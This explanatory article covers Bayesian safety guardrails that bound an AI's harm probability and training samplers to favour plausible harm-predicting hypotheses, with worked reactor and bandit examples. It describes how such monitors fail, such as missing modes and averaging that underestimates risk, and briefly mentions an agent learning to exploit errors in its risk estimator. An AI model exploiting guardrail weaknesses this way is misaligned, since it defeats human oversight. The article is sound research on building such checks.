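# Training hypothesis samplers to favour plausible explanations that predict harm

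## Why a safety check would look for harmful explanations

A Bayesian safety check decides whether an AI system may carry out an action it has proposed. The check considers many candidate explanations of the available evidence, works out what each predicts the action would lead to, and blocks the action if the estimated risk is too high. If the check examines explanations in proportion to their probability, it may never reach an improbable one that predicts disaster, and will then pass the action as safe. Harm-tilted training is a proposed remedy in which a neural network learns to generate plausible explanations that predict harm, so that the check uses its limited computing time on explanations that could change its decision.

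The proposal came from research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. He and his collaborators wanted to know whether a system that only estimates probabilities could serve as a safety check on a system that takes actions.

### A committee in which one member is right

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the known data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. For each proposed action, every member estimates the probability that it will cause harm. Averaging the estimates gives the members equal votes, which works well if the majority agrees with the member who is right. But suppose nine members out of ten put the risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, so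 a rule that permits anything under 10% allows the action, even though the real risk is 90% if the tenth member's theory is correct.

Taking the highest of the ten answers removes this danger, because the true probability of harm cannot exceed it, whichever member turns out to be right. However, a single alarmist can then veto everything. Committee members are also not equally wise in practice, so Bengio and colleagues correct for the plausibility of each member's theory, which requires Bayesian probability.

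A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the evidence that also predicts what an action would lead to. Its prior is its probability before anyone looks at the data. Priors usually favour simple hypotheses. In his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data. The posterior, written p(h) for a hypothesis h, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all hypotheses. If one hypothesis has a prior of 0.8 and a likelihood of 0.1, and its only rival has a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.4, both products are 0.08, so the two are equally plausible.

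Each hypothesis h also gives a probability, s(h), that the proposed action will do harm. In the committee, s is a member's answer and p is the member's credibility.

A guardrail is an algorithm that uses these numbers to estimate the risk of a proposed action in a given situation, and rejects the action if the estimate passes a threshold. It checks each action at run time because nobody could test a system in advance on every possible pair of query and answer. The simplest guardrail uses the average of s weighted by p, which statisticians call the posterior predictive probability of harm (predictive harm, or Z, for short). This average works like the committee's vote and has the same flaw, though its weights are better.

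### The cautious-hypothesis bound

Bengio and colleagues prove two main results that replace the vote with something closer to the worst answer. Both give an upper bound on s(T), the probability of harm under the true hypothesis T, using only quantities that a computer could in principle calculate without knowing which hypothesis is true.

Their Proposition 3.3 concerns the cautious hypothesis C, the single hypothesis with the largest product p(h) × s(h). It is the explanation that best combines being believable with being alarming. After enough data, the proposition states, the cautious hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true one:

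s(T) ≤ s(C)

A guardrail can therefore find C, read off its harm prediction, and reject the action if that number is over the threshold.

The proof is short. The data must be i.i.d., meaning that the observations are independent and all come from the same source. Under that condition evidence piles up for the truth, and from some point on no hypothesis has a higher posterior than T, so p(T) ≥ p(C). And because C has the largest product of all, p(C) × s(C) ≥ p(T) × s(T). Chaining the two gives

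p(T) × s(C) ≥ p(C) × s(C) ≥ p(T) × s(T)

and dividing through by p(T) leaves the bound.

The result requires a prior that gives the truth a probability above zero, over a list of hypotheses that may be infinite but must be countable. To show why the condition on the truth matters, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that admits only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

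A less visible condition is that no two hypotheses may give the same probabilities to all observations. Two explanations break this condition if they agree about all past and future data and disagree only about whether some action is deadly, which is the kind of disagreement a safety check is meant to handle.

The proposition guarantees that the bound holds once there is "enough data", but it does not specify how much is enough. That depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the observations. The further a rival's predictions are from those of the true hypothesis, the more each observation adds, on average, to the true hypothesis's lead over it. Before there is enough data, the bound can fail badly. For example, suppose a harmless-looking hypothesis has posterior 0.6 and harm probability 0.2, the true hypothesis has posterior 0.1 and harm probability 0.9, and all the others predict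 almost no harm. The products of posterior and harm probability are 0.12 for the harmless-looking hypothesis and 0.09 for the true one, so the harmless-looking hypothesis is the cautious one, and the guardrail puts the risk at 20% when it is 90%.

### The credible-set bound

Data from a system that acts are rarely i.i.d., because the system's actions change what it sees next. Proposition 4.5 drops the i.i.d. assumption and also allows different hypotheses to predict the same observations. It uses a credible set of hypotheses instead of a single cautious one, and takes the worst harm prediction in the set.

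To build the set, rank the hypotheses from most to least plausible. Pick a number α between 0 and 1. Keep each hypothesis whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of everything ranked at or above it. With posteriors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and α at 0.2, the top two stay: 0.3 is 37.5% of the running total of 0.8, while 0.15 is only about 16% of 0.95. A smaller α lets more hypotheses in. The bound is then

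s(T) ≤ the largest s(h) among hypotheses h in the credible set

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time step and for every context at once, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis.

The reason is that the data are unlikely to push the posterior of the true hypothesis, T, far below its prior. If the data come from T, the reciprocal of T's posterior does not rise on average over time. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had a probability greater than δ of multiplying by 1/δ, a buyer could make money on average by waiting for the jump, so that probability can be at most δ. Likewise, the probability that T's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. A hypothesis with a posterior of α or more is always in the credible set, because the running total never exceeds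 1. So as long as T's posterior is at least α, T is in the set, and the highest predicted probability of harm in the set is at least as high as T's.

Here the prior must still give the truth a positive probability, and whoever sets α must also know roughly how large that probability is. For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ at 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005. If the true hypothesis takes hundreds of bits to write down, its prior probability is so small that the credible set would have to include almost any hypothesis.

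The product p × s also gives a guarantee without i.i.d. data, but a weak one. By Proposition 4.3, s(T) is at most the largest product p(h) × s(h) divided by the product of δ and the prior of T. With the numbers just used, this bound is 20,480 times the largest p(h) × s(h). Since a probability can't exceed 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. This is often the case, and Bengio and colleagues recommend the credible set instead.

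One of their examples shows why it is useful to keep several hypotheses. Suppose "harm" means harm that happens under one hypothesis and harm that gets recorded under another. As long as the recording works, the two predict the same data, so no amount of evidence changes their relative plausibility. Their predictions differ only when somebody tampers with the record. If α is small enough, both hypotheses will very probably stay in the credible set. If tampering also counts as harmful under the hypothesis about real harm, a guardrail that takes that hypothesis into account can then stop the first attempt.

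### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulation of a bandit, which in machine learning is a set of levers, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. There are ten arms, each with a visible list of ten random zeros and ones. There is also a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and an arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its own list and the hidden list have a one. Each pull adds random noise to the reward. Each of the 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible hidden lists is a hypothesis. The agent starts by treating all the hypotheses as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every pull. It chooses arms at random, favouring those it expects to give higher rewards.

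Harm here means the bandit exploding. It explodes when a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, set at about the average payoff expected from the best arm. The best arms are therefore the most dangerous, and they stand in for cases where profit and safety conflict. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail forbids every arm. The results come from 10,000 episodes for each setting.

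| Guardrail | Rejects an arm when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | the true hypothesis puts harm above the threshold | almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | the predictive harm Z is above the threshold | no deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Cautious hypothesis (Prop. 3.3) | the cautious hypothesis puts harm above the threshold | very conservative, much like the credible set with α near 0 |
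| Credible set (Prop. 4.5) | the worst prediction in the set is above the threshold | α near 0: few deaths and little reward; α near 1: few rejections and frequent deaths |

The cheating guardrail has access to the hidden list and serves as a benchmark. It also loses many episodes at a threshold of 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately and the risk accumulates over repeated actions. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times in a row has about a 93% chance of dying.

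For the credible set, α controls the trade-off between deaths and reward. Raising it increases reward up to a point, after which the agent dies too early to keep earning. At middling values, the guardrail does about as well as the plain posterior predictive, sometimes better on both deaths and reward and sometimes worse on both. In this world, searching for alarming hypotheses made the agent safer than averaging over hypotheses mainly when the guardrail rejected nearly everything, which also reduced reward.

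A guardrail that uses such bounds can look reliable on average and still fail on the dangerous actions it is meant to stop. In a separate measurement, the agent chose arms at random and explosions did not end the episode. The credible set overestimated the true harm more often than the theory requires, even at large α. But the high overall rate of overestimates came from the less dangerous arms. For arms whose true harm probability was 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

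The cautious-hypothesis guardrail did well at preventing deaths even though the bandit breaks both of its conditions (the data are not i.i.d., and some hidden lists lead to identical rewards). An experiment with ten arms and 1,024 hypotheses is weak evidence that this would carry over to other settings. Every result also depends on exact calculation, which is possible because a computer can go through all 1,024 hypotheses at each step. Bengio calls these "toy settings" for that reason in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a summary for general readers.

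### Why exact search fails

The number of possible hypotheses doubles with every bit of description. Ten bits give 1,024 hypotheses, and a hundred bits give more than 10³⁰, far too many to examine one by one. A realistic explanation of the world, with its causes, mechanisms and unobserved facts, takes far more than a hundred bits.

Checking a given hypothesis is often easy, but finding the one worth checking is hard. One can compute a hypothesis's prior, likelihood and harm prediction, so their product is known up to a constant that does not affect which hypothesis scores highest. Averaging over hypotheses is also hard, because the posterior requires a sum over all the alternatives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with wet grass. The chance that grass is wet given rain is simple to state, but the chance that it rained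 given wet grass depends on snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of them.

The credible set is even harder to work with. Whether a hypothesis belongs to it depends on the combined posterior of all the hypotheses that outrank it, so examining that hypothesis alone isn't enough to tell. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior. Searching by the product of plausibility and harm is easier, but it gives a weaker guarantee than searching the credible set, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

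A natural fallback is to sample hypotheses from the posterior and look at what they predict. This can be adequate for estimating the predictive harm, since a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.001 cannot add more than 0.001 to the average. If the guardrail's threshold is well above 0.001, missing that hypothesis does not matter. But the threshold for catastrophes may have to be below 0.001, and the worst-case bounds do not depend on the average. A perfect sampler that draws 100 hypotheses has a 90% chance of missing one whose posterior is 0.001. If the posterior is 0.0001, it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the hypothesis even once.

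### Samplers that learn, and the modes they miss

Perfect samplers do not exist for large spaces. The traditional tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some hypothesis and makes small random changes, tending to keep those that raise the probability. It works poorly when the probable hypotheses form modes, which are clusters of similar hypotheses separated by wide stretches of improbable ones. A chain of small steps can take exponentially long to cross from one mode to the next. In a safety check on a new drug, one mode might contain the explanations in which the drug is harmless, and another the explanations in which it damages the liver.

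An amortized sampler instead does a large amount of computation once, in training, so that each later use takes little. A neural network is trained on many hypotheses until it can produce new ones directly in a single pass. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's ability to generalise as a further advantage. If it has found modes at three corners of a square, it may predict another at the fourth, whereas a Markov chain discards that information.

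The central amortized sampler in the harm-tilted proposal is the GFlowNet, short for generative flow network. It builds an object piece by piece, such as a molecule from fragments or a causal graph from arrows. Its designer supplies a reward, a non-negative score for each finished object, and training aims to make the network produce every object with a probability proportional to its reward. An object with twice the reward should turn up twice as often. A GFlowNet should keep returning to all the high-reward objects, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the object with the highest reward and can stop when it finds one. If the objects are hypotheses and the reward is prior times likelihood, the network becomes a sampler for the posterior. Training reduces a loss, such as the trajectory balance loss, which compares the probability of a building path with the reward at its end.

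What the network learns depends heavily on which hypotheses it is trained on. In on-policy training, it learns only from hypotheses it has drawn itself. In off-policy training, some or all of them come from elsewhere, such as a more random version of the network or a store of earlier finds. Variational inference, an older family of learned approximations, has a well-known tendency to settle on one mode and miss the rest, which Jain and colleagues attribute to on-policy training. GFlowNets can be trained off-policy without the noisy corrections that variational methods would need. But in theory they are guaranteed to learn the right distribution only if the training examples could include any object, the network is large enough and training goes on long enough. Jain and colleagues list the best way to choose the examples as an unsolved problem.

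Bengio sorts the errors of a learned posterior into three kinds. Slightly wrong probabilities are tolerable, because one can measure the error and leave a margin for it. Spurious modes, where the network treats a bad hypothesis as plausible, mostly make the guardrail too careful. Missing modes, where the network gives almost no probability to a plausible hypothesis, are "the really serious danger", because the guardrail can then be confident and wrong about harm. They are also hard to notice from the network's own samples, since it almost never draws those hypotheses and so gets no correction on them. Bengio proposes exploring the space of hypotheses, not the real world, by drawing training examples from a more exploratory source than the network itself.

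### An open problem, so far without a direct test

Bengio and colleagues end with six open problems. One is how to find a cautious but plausible hypothesis efficiently, because the guardrail must repeat the search for each action. They suggest amortized inference, for example sampling hypotheses at a low or annealed temperature. A low temperature makes a sampler favour the highest-scoring candidates more strongly, and annealing means lowering the temperature gradually. They make this suggestion in one sentence, without an algorithm or experiment, but cite work that combined these techniques with learned samplers on other problems, such as scheduling and reconstructing evolutionary trees.

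Bengio's earlier essay proposes sampling hypotheses from their distribution given that the action causes harm. This means weighting each hypothesis by its plausibility times the probability of harm if it is true. He compares this to how people hesitate before a risky decision when a worst-case scenario comes to mind.

Other open problems on the list limit what a better search could achieve. A simple hypothesis that fits all the data may still wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm, and a good search will find that hypothesis too. A full explanation of the world may be too large to generate, so the guardrail may have to work with partial explanations. The agent under supervision may also learn to exploit errors in the network that estimates its risk.

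A limited search of preprints from June 2025 to early October 2026 found no experiment that trains a hypothesis sampler on a harm-tilted target and then checks which catastrophic hypotheses it recovers, though such a test may exist under another name. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest theoretical work, and it gives a formal argument without experiments. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. A learned component called the Explainer proposes unobserved facts that the prediction should take into account, choosing them for their relevance to the question, with no extra weight for harm. Questions about harm must make up more than a negligible share of the training examples, but this gives the network practice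 at predicting harm, not at finding the explanations that predict it.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) combines a GFlowNet with a measure of harm and compares it with seven simpler methods. However, its network samples conversation strategies rather than explanations of evidence. Other GFlowNets do sample explanations, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried them only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI systems to generate.

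## The target: plausibility multiplied by harm

Training a sampler means pushing it towards a target distribution. For an ordinary posterior sampler the target is the posterior, p(h). The harm-tilted target multiplies p(h) by a harm score s(h), a non-negative measure of how harmful the proposed action would be if h were true, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

q(h) = p(h) × s(h) / Z

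Z is the sum of p × s over all hypotheses. For now, s is the probability of harm, so Z is the predictive harm.

A GFlowNet can learn to sample from q without the value of Z, because its rewards need only be proportional to q. This takes one more harm prediction per hypothesis than sampling from the plain posterior.

### Conditioning on a harm that has not happened

Suppose somebody takes the action, harm follows, and nothing else comes to light. Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the new fact, then divides by the overall probability of that fact. Hypothesis h gave harm the probability s(h), and the overall probability of harm is Z, so

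P(h | evidence and harm) = p(h) × s(h) / Z = q(h)

The tilted target is therefore the posterior that an investigator would hold after the accident, computed before anyone has acted. Each sample from it is a possible answer to the question "If this went wrong, what was true?" Bengio proposed the same conditional distribution in his 2024 essay.

The calculation treats harm as an additional, imaginary observation, so any method that can sample a posterior can in principle sample q too. But this observation depends on the action and the situation. Changing either gives each hypothesis a new s, which changes the target even if the evidence stays the same.

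q(h) is also the share of the predictive harm that comes from h. If one family of explanations contributes a fifth of Z, a perfect tilted sampler takes a fifth of its draws from that family.

### A reactor with five explanations

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An AI that runs a chemical plant proposes heating a reactor to speed up production, and harm means the reactor ruptures. Five hypotheses of differing plausibility fit the plant's records.

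| Hypothesis | p | s | p × s | q | Draws per appearance, plain | Draws per appearance, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reaction behaves as it always has | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 4.8% | 1.1 | 21 |
| B: deposits have narrowed the cooling pipes | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.0035 | 18.5% | 14 | 5.4 |
| C: an impurity makes the reaction give off more heat | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 52.9% | 40 | 1.9 |
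| D: the thermometer reads low, and the reactor is already too hot | 0.0049 | 0.90 | 0.00441 | 23.3% | 204 | 4.3 |
| E: a second reaction starts and makes gas faster than the valve can vent it | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 189 |

The products add up to Z = 0.01891, a predictive harm of about 1.9%. A guardrail that allows anything under 10% would let the AI heat the reactor. A plain sampler would probably not produce D or E in a hundred draws.

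Under the tilt, A falls from 90% of the draws to under 5%. It keeps some probability because a vessel can rupture through bad luck even when the reaction behaves as usual. The tilt changes the odds between any two hypotheses by the ratio of their harm scores. For A and D that ratio is 900, so A goes from 184 times as probable as D to about a fifth as probable. A 95% chance of seeing E at least once takes about 565 tilted draws, compared with about 30,000 plain ones.

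The tilted draws exaggerate the danger by design, with an average harm probability of 44%. Reading them as probabilities requires first weighting each draw in inverse proportion to its harm score.

### How far the tilt can lift a hypothesis

Dividing q by p gives s/Z. Since s is a probability of harm, it cannot exceed 1, so no hypothesis can be more than 1/Z times as frequent under q as under p. In the reactor example, this limit is about 53. E reaches it because its harm score is 1. D rises 48-fold, C 21-fold and B less than threefold.

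A hypothesis with a negligible posterior stays rare even when its probability is multiplied by 53. If E had a posterior of one in a billion, it would appear about once in 19 million tilted draws. As a rule of thumb, a hypothesis appears at a useful rate only if its posterior is not tiny compared with Z. This prevents alarming hypotheses with no support in the evidence from blocking every action. But a true hypothesis will also stay rare if a poor prior or misleading data have given it a negligible posterior.

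The ceiling is also low wherever predictive harm is already high. Suppose A put the risk of rupture at 30%. Z would then be about 0.288 and the ceiling about 3.5. A would make up 94% of the tilted draws, and E would appear once in about 2,900. This matters to operators who have accepted a large, familiar risk and want to hear about an unfamiliar one. It hardly affects a guardrail that only has to allow or reject the action, because the average alone would lead it to reject.

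The ceiling rises as Z falls. Any action with predictive harm below a 1% threshold has a ceiling above 100. The tilt is therefore strongest for the actions that a guardrail based on averages would allow.

### What samples add to the single cautious hypothesis

In the reactor example, the cautious hypothesis is C, which has the largest product of plausibility and harm. The risk is 40% if C is true and 90% if D is true. Proposition 3.3 of Bengio and colleagues does not yet apply, because the data have not made D the most plausible hypothesis. A search that returns only the maximum misses D, although D's product is almost half as large as C's. Ten tilted draws have a 93% chance of including D at least once, compared with about 5% for ten plain draws.

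The maximum also depends on how finely the hypotheses divide up the possibilities. Suppose a chemist splits C into ten equally plausible variants, one for each impurity that might be in the batch, all with C's harm probability. Each variant has a product of 0.001, so D now has the largest product, and the guardrail's figure jumps from 40% to 90% without any new evidence. Under the tilted target, the ten variants share the 52.9% that C had, and D keeps its 23.3%. If the catastrophic hypotheses form several modes, sampling gives each mode its full weight, whereas the maximum depends only on the single highest point.

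Replacing the cautious hypothesis with the most alarming draw would be a mistake, though. E appears in about 5% of batches of ten tilted draws and in more than 99% of batches of a thousand, so a guardrail that used the highest harm prediction in the batch would become stricter the more hypotheses it sampled. The guardrail still has to check how plausible each sampled hypothesis is, which it can do by multiplying the hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and comparing the result with the same product for the best hypothesis found so far.

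### The same product in statistics

The product of plausibility and a score also arises in importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating the average of a function f under a distribution p using samples from another distribution, called the proposal. The method weights each sampled value of f by p divided by the proposal's probability, which corrects for not sampling from p. A good proposal makes the estimate vary less, and for a non-negative f the best proposal is proportional to p × f. If p is plausibility and f is the harm score, this is the harm-tilted target.

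The reactor example shows why this proposal is the best. A draw of D gives 0.90 × 0.0049 / 0.2332 = 0.0189, and a draw of A gives 0.001 × 0.90 / 0.0476 = 0.0189. Every draw gives Z, so one is enough. We can't write down the exact proposal without already knowing Z, so in practice we try to approximate it. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. If a proposal gives too little probability to a region that matters, draws rarely land there, and the correction multiplies the few that do by enormous weights.

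Bayesian problems have a further difficulty, because the constant that turns prior times likelihood into a posterior probability is usually unknown. The standard remedy is to divide the weighted sum of f by the sum of the weights, so that the constant cancels. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, show what this costs. The numerator depends on p × f and the denominator on p alone, yet the same draws have to serve for both. Draws from the posterior seldom land where f is large. Draws from p × f seldom land on the ordinary hypotheses that make up most of the denominator. Even with the best possible proposal, the squared error for a large number N of draws cannot fall below

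(average distance of f from its own mean)² / N

In the reactor example, the large-sample formulas give about 2,200 plain draws for a typical error of 10% of Z. Tilted draws alone need about 1,600, and the best possible single proposal needs about 290. Tilted draws improve so little on plain ones because they rarely include A, which holds 90% of the posterior. A batch of 20 tilted draws contains no A about 38% of the time, and reweighting then tends to put the risk near 18%, almost ten times too high.

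Rainforth and colleagues propose estimating the numerator and the denominator separately, with one sampler aimed at p × f and another at p. (If f can be negative, a third sampler handles its negative part.) They prove that if each sampler matches its target perfectly, one draw from each gives the exact answer. A guardrail would therefore keep the plain posterior sampler and run a tilted one beside it.

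They illustrate the gain with an unknown quantity and one noisy measurement of it. The posterior is concentrated around 5.4, while f is zero below 8 and climbs steeply above it, so the estimate depends on a thin tail of the posterior, as in many safety checks. With two hand-made proposals, the errors were about 100 times smaller than with the best possible single proposal. The advantage shrinks when p and p × f are similar. The two-sampler method can then even do worse, because a single sampler uses the same draws for the numerator and denominator, so their errors partly cancel. *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (Llorente, Martino and Delgado, 2025) continues this work with a technique that computes normalising constants through a chain of intermediate distributions.

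### Neural networks that learn the product

Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019) used neural networks as the separate samplers in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, the closest statistical precursor to a harm-tilted hypothesis sampler. To train the tilted network, they draw an unknown x from the prior and simulate the data y that x would produce. They then adjust the network to assign more probability to x given y, scaling the adjustment by f(x). Over many examples, the network's output for any given data approaches the distribution proportional to p × f, and they never have to calculate a posterior.

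The network can also take a description of the function as an input, so that one network works for a whole family of functions. In a safety check, the description would be the proposed action, and whoever trains the network would have to choose which actions to train it on. When f is large only where the prior is low, ordinary simulation rarely produces a useful training example. Goliński and colleagues recommend drawing the examples from the prior times f in that case, which can be done once, before training begins.

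Their first experiment estimates the probability that an unknown quantity exceeds a cutoff, given a noisy measurement. Here f is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it, so the answer is a posterior probability of an event, just as Z is. With one unknown, a network trained only on the posterior typically produced no draws above the cutoff, so it estimated the probability as zero. The pair of networks beat the theoretical limit for any single proposal. A half-and-half mixture of the two networks, used as a single proposal, came close to that limit but needed about 1,000 times as many draws as the pair for the same relative error. With five unknowns, the pair still did better than the posterior network and the mixture but no longer beat the theoretical limit, probably because the learned proposals were poorer.

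In a second experiment, a hypothetical oncologist must decide whether to give a cancer patient an invasive treatment. She has two noisy measurements of the tumour, taken at different times, and a simulator of how tumours grow. The networks estimate the expected loss from giving the treatment. The posterior network needed about 10,000 draws to match the accuracy the pair reached with two draws from each network.

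These gains are large, but they concern the error of an average, and an average can be accurate even if the sampler misses a catastrophic hypothesis. In the reactor example, E contributes 0.0001 to a Z of 0.01891. A tilted sampler that never produced E could still estimate the predictive harm to within about half a percent, which would be an excellent result in this literature, but a safety check that relied on it to find E would fail. The unknowns in these experiments were also numerical quantities in models the researchers had specified. Such quantities are much easier to sample than explanations a network must build piece by piece.

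### Why people think of disasters first

People may search their own expectations in a similar way. They tend to overestimate the probability of events that come to mind easily, such as terrorist attacks. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that this "availability bias", which psychologists usually treat as irrational, can be a sensible use of limited time. They model a decision-maker who has time to imagine only a few possible outcomes of an action and averages their utility, meaning how good or bad they are. They then ask which outcomes should come to mind.

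The first example is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver. The player gains one unit of utility from the thrill with probability 5/6 and loses a billion units by dying with probability 1/6. A person who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 outcomes to decline the game at least 99.99% of the time. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet might lead to a disaster with a probability of one in a million. The person would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering that disaster even once.

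The estimate fluctuates least if outcomes come to mind in proportion to their probability times the distance of their utility from the average. The person is trying to estimate that average, so Lieder and colleagues replace it with past experience, or with zero where there is none. With zero, the rule is probability times the size of the utility. They call this utility-weighted sampling. A person who samples this way and imagines only one outcome declines Russian roulette at least 99.99% of the time, and thinks of the one-in-a-million disaster at least 99.85% of the time. The estimates are biased even after reweighting. A single draw makes Russian roulette look about six times worse than it is, but the decision is still correct.

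Unlike the harm-tilted target, this rule favours jackpots as well as disasters, because it uses the size of the utility regardless of its sign. The 1/Z ceiling also does not apply, because utility has no upper limit. For any score, the largest factor by which an outcome's probability can rise is the highest score divided by the average score. In the one-in-a-million example this is about a million, enough to make a very unlikely outcome the first one that comes to mind.

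In the model, each experience leaves a memory trace, and more extreme experiences leave stronger traces. The brain recalls traces in proportion to their strength, so it does not have to multiply probabilities by utilities. A gambler who has lost a dollar 1,345 times and won $1,000 once may remember the win about as readily as the losses.

To test the model, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found that people tended to overestimate the more extreme events by more. Across the 37 events analysed, the rank correlation was 0.46 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). For individual judgments it was only 0.14. Participants overestimated suicides by 927% and divorces by 27%, and slightly underestimated headaches. They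 did not significantly overestimate serious injury or illness, although they rated it among the five most extreme events.

The correlation is consistent with the model, but it has another possible explanation. Murder and suicide are rare as well as extreme, and people who guess towards the middle of the range will overestimate anything rare. Lieder and colleagues answer this kind of objection by citing earlier experiments in which people overestimated extreme outcomes regardless of how often those outcomes had occurred.

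## The harm score and how its shape steers the search

In the examples so far, the harm score s was a probability of harm, but any non-negative score can be used in the product p × s. The choice of score determines which hypotheses even a perfect sampler will produce. An indicator score is 1 if a hypothesis predicts enough harm to pass a cutoff and 0 otherwise. A severity score measures the amount of harm, such as the expected number of injuries, and has no upper limit.

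### Three scores for the same reactor

The table shows how often a perfect sampler would produce each of the five reactor hypotheses under each kind of score. The indicator is 1 when the probability of a rupture is at least 50%. For the severity score, suppose a rupture would injure two people under hypotheses A to D but 1,000 under E, because the extra gas would drift into a nearby town.

| Hypothesis | Plain posterior | Tilted by probability | Tilted by indicator | Tilted by severity |
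|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: normal reaction | 90% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.3% |
| B: narrowed cooling pipes | 7% | 18.5% | 0 | 5.1% |
| C: impurity | 2.5% | 52.9% | 0 | 14.5% |
| D: faulty thermometer | 0.49% | 23.3% | 98% | 6.4% |
| E: second reaction | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 72.7% |

The probability score favours C, which is neither the most plausible explanation nor the most dangerous.

The indicator removes every hypothesis below the cutoff and leaves the rest in the same proportions as in the plain posterior, so D is still 49 times as common as E. This suits a guardrail that only checks whether some plausible hypothesis puts the risk above a threshold, because every draw goes to a hypothesis that could change the result. But the mix of draws depends heavily on the cutoff. At 50%, the sampler never produces C, although C accounts for more than half of the predictive harm. At 30%, C gets 83% of the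 draws and D drops to 16%.

The severity score raises E to 73%, which may suit an operator who worries more about the town than the plant. But a severity score, like utility, doesn't limit the tilt. Suppose a sixth hypothesis has a posterior of one in a million and predicts that the reactor will poison the water of a million people. Its product is 1, so it would take 88% of the draws. The sum of the products can even be infinite, which leaves no target distribution to sample from. If the hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, this happens when the prior halves with every extra bit of description while the worst predicted severity doubles. Capping the score keeps the sum finite.

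*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) uses an even steeper score to search for ways that robots and power grids might fail. It multiplies the plausibility of each set of conditions by e raised to the power of its severity. Ten extra units of severity multiply the weight by about 22,000, so the choice of units determines how far severity can outweigh plausibility. The paper's proof that the sampler converges assumes that plausibility eventually falls off faster than severity can grow. That assumption is reasonable for wind speeds with a bell-shaped distribution, but nobody can check it for all possible explanations of the world.

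*RADIUM* (2024) counts only the cost above a failure threshold in its formula for repairing a robot's control policy. A harm score could likewise stay at zero up to a tolerable level of damage and rise from there.

### Where the scores come from

Bengio and colleagues split the probability of harm into what a hypothesis predicts will happen and whether that outcome counts as harm:

s(h) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome if h is true) × P(harm given the outcome)

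A fixed rule can supply the second factor. For the reactor, it might count any pressure above the vessel's rating as harm. A language model that has learned human preferences could also judge the outcomes, though perhaps unreliably.

Another of their open problems is how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into probabilities. Labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, so they suggest that a system should learn to translate such rules into formal statements and keep several interpretations where the wording is ambiguous. Each hypothesis then includes an interpretation of the rule, so two hypotheses might agree that gas will leak into a sealed room but disagree about whether that counts as harm.

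If the judge scores a harmless hypothesis too high, a slower, more careful check can correct the mistake later, but a catastrophic hypothesis scored close to zero becomes another missing mode.

### Averaging noisy scores

There are usually too many possible outcomes to add up, so a practical system would simulate a few and score those. The score of a hypothesis then varies from one simulation to the next. Suppose that under some hypothesis a relief valve sticks half the time. The harm score is 0.99 when it sticks and 0.0001 when it opens. The probability of harm is the ordinary average:

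(0.99 + 0.0001) / 2 ≈ 0.495

Training losses such as trajectory balance, however, work with the logarithm of the reward. If each training step uses one fresh score and the loss is a squared difference of logarithms, the network settles on the average of the logarithms. Converted back, that average is the geometric mean:

√(0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.00995

The network therefore learns to sample the hypothesis as if its risk were 1%, which is about fifty times too low. A hypothesis with a steady 2% risk and the same posterior would appear twice as often. If D in the reactor example had these two scores, it would make up one draw in 300, when it should make up about one in 7.

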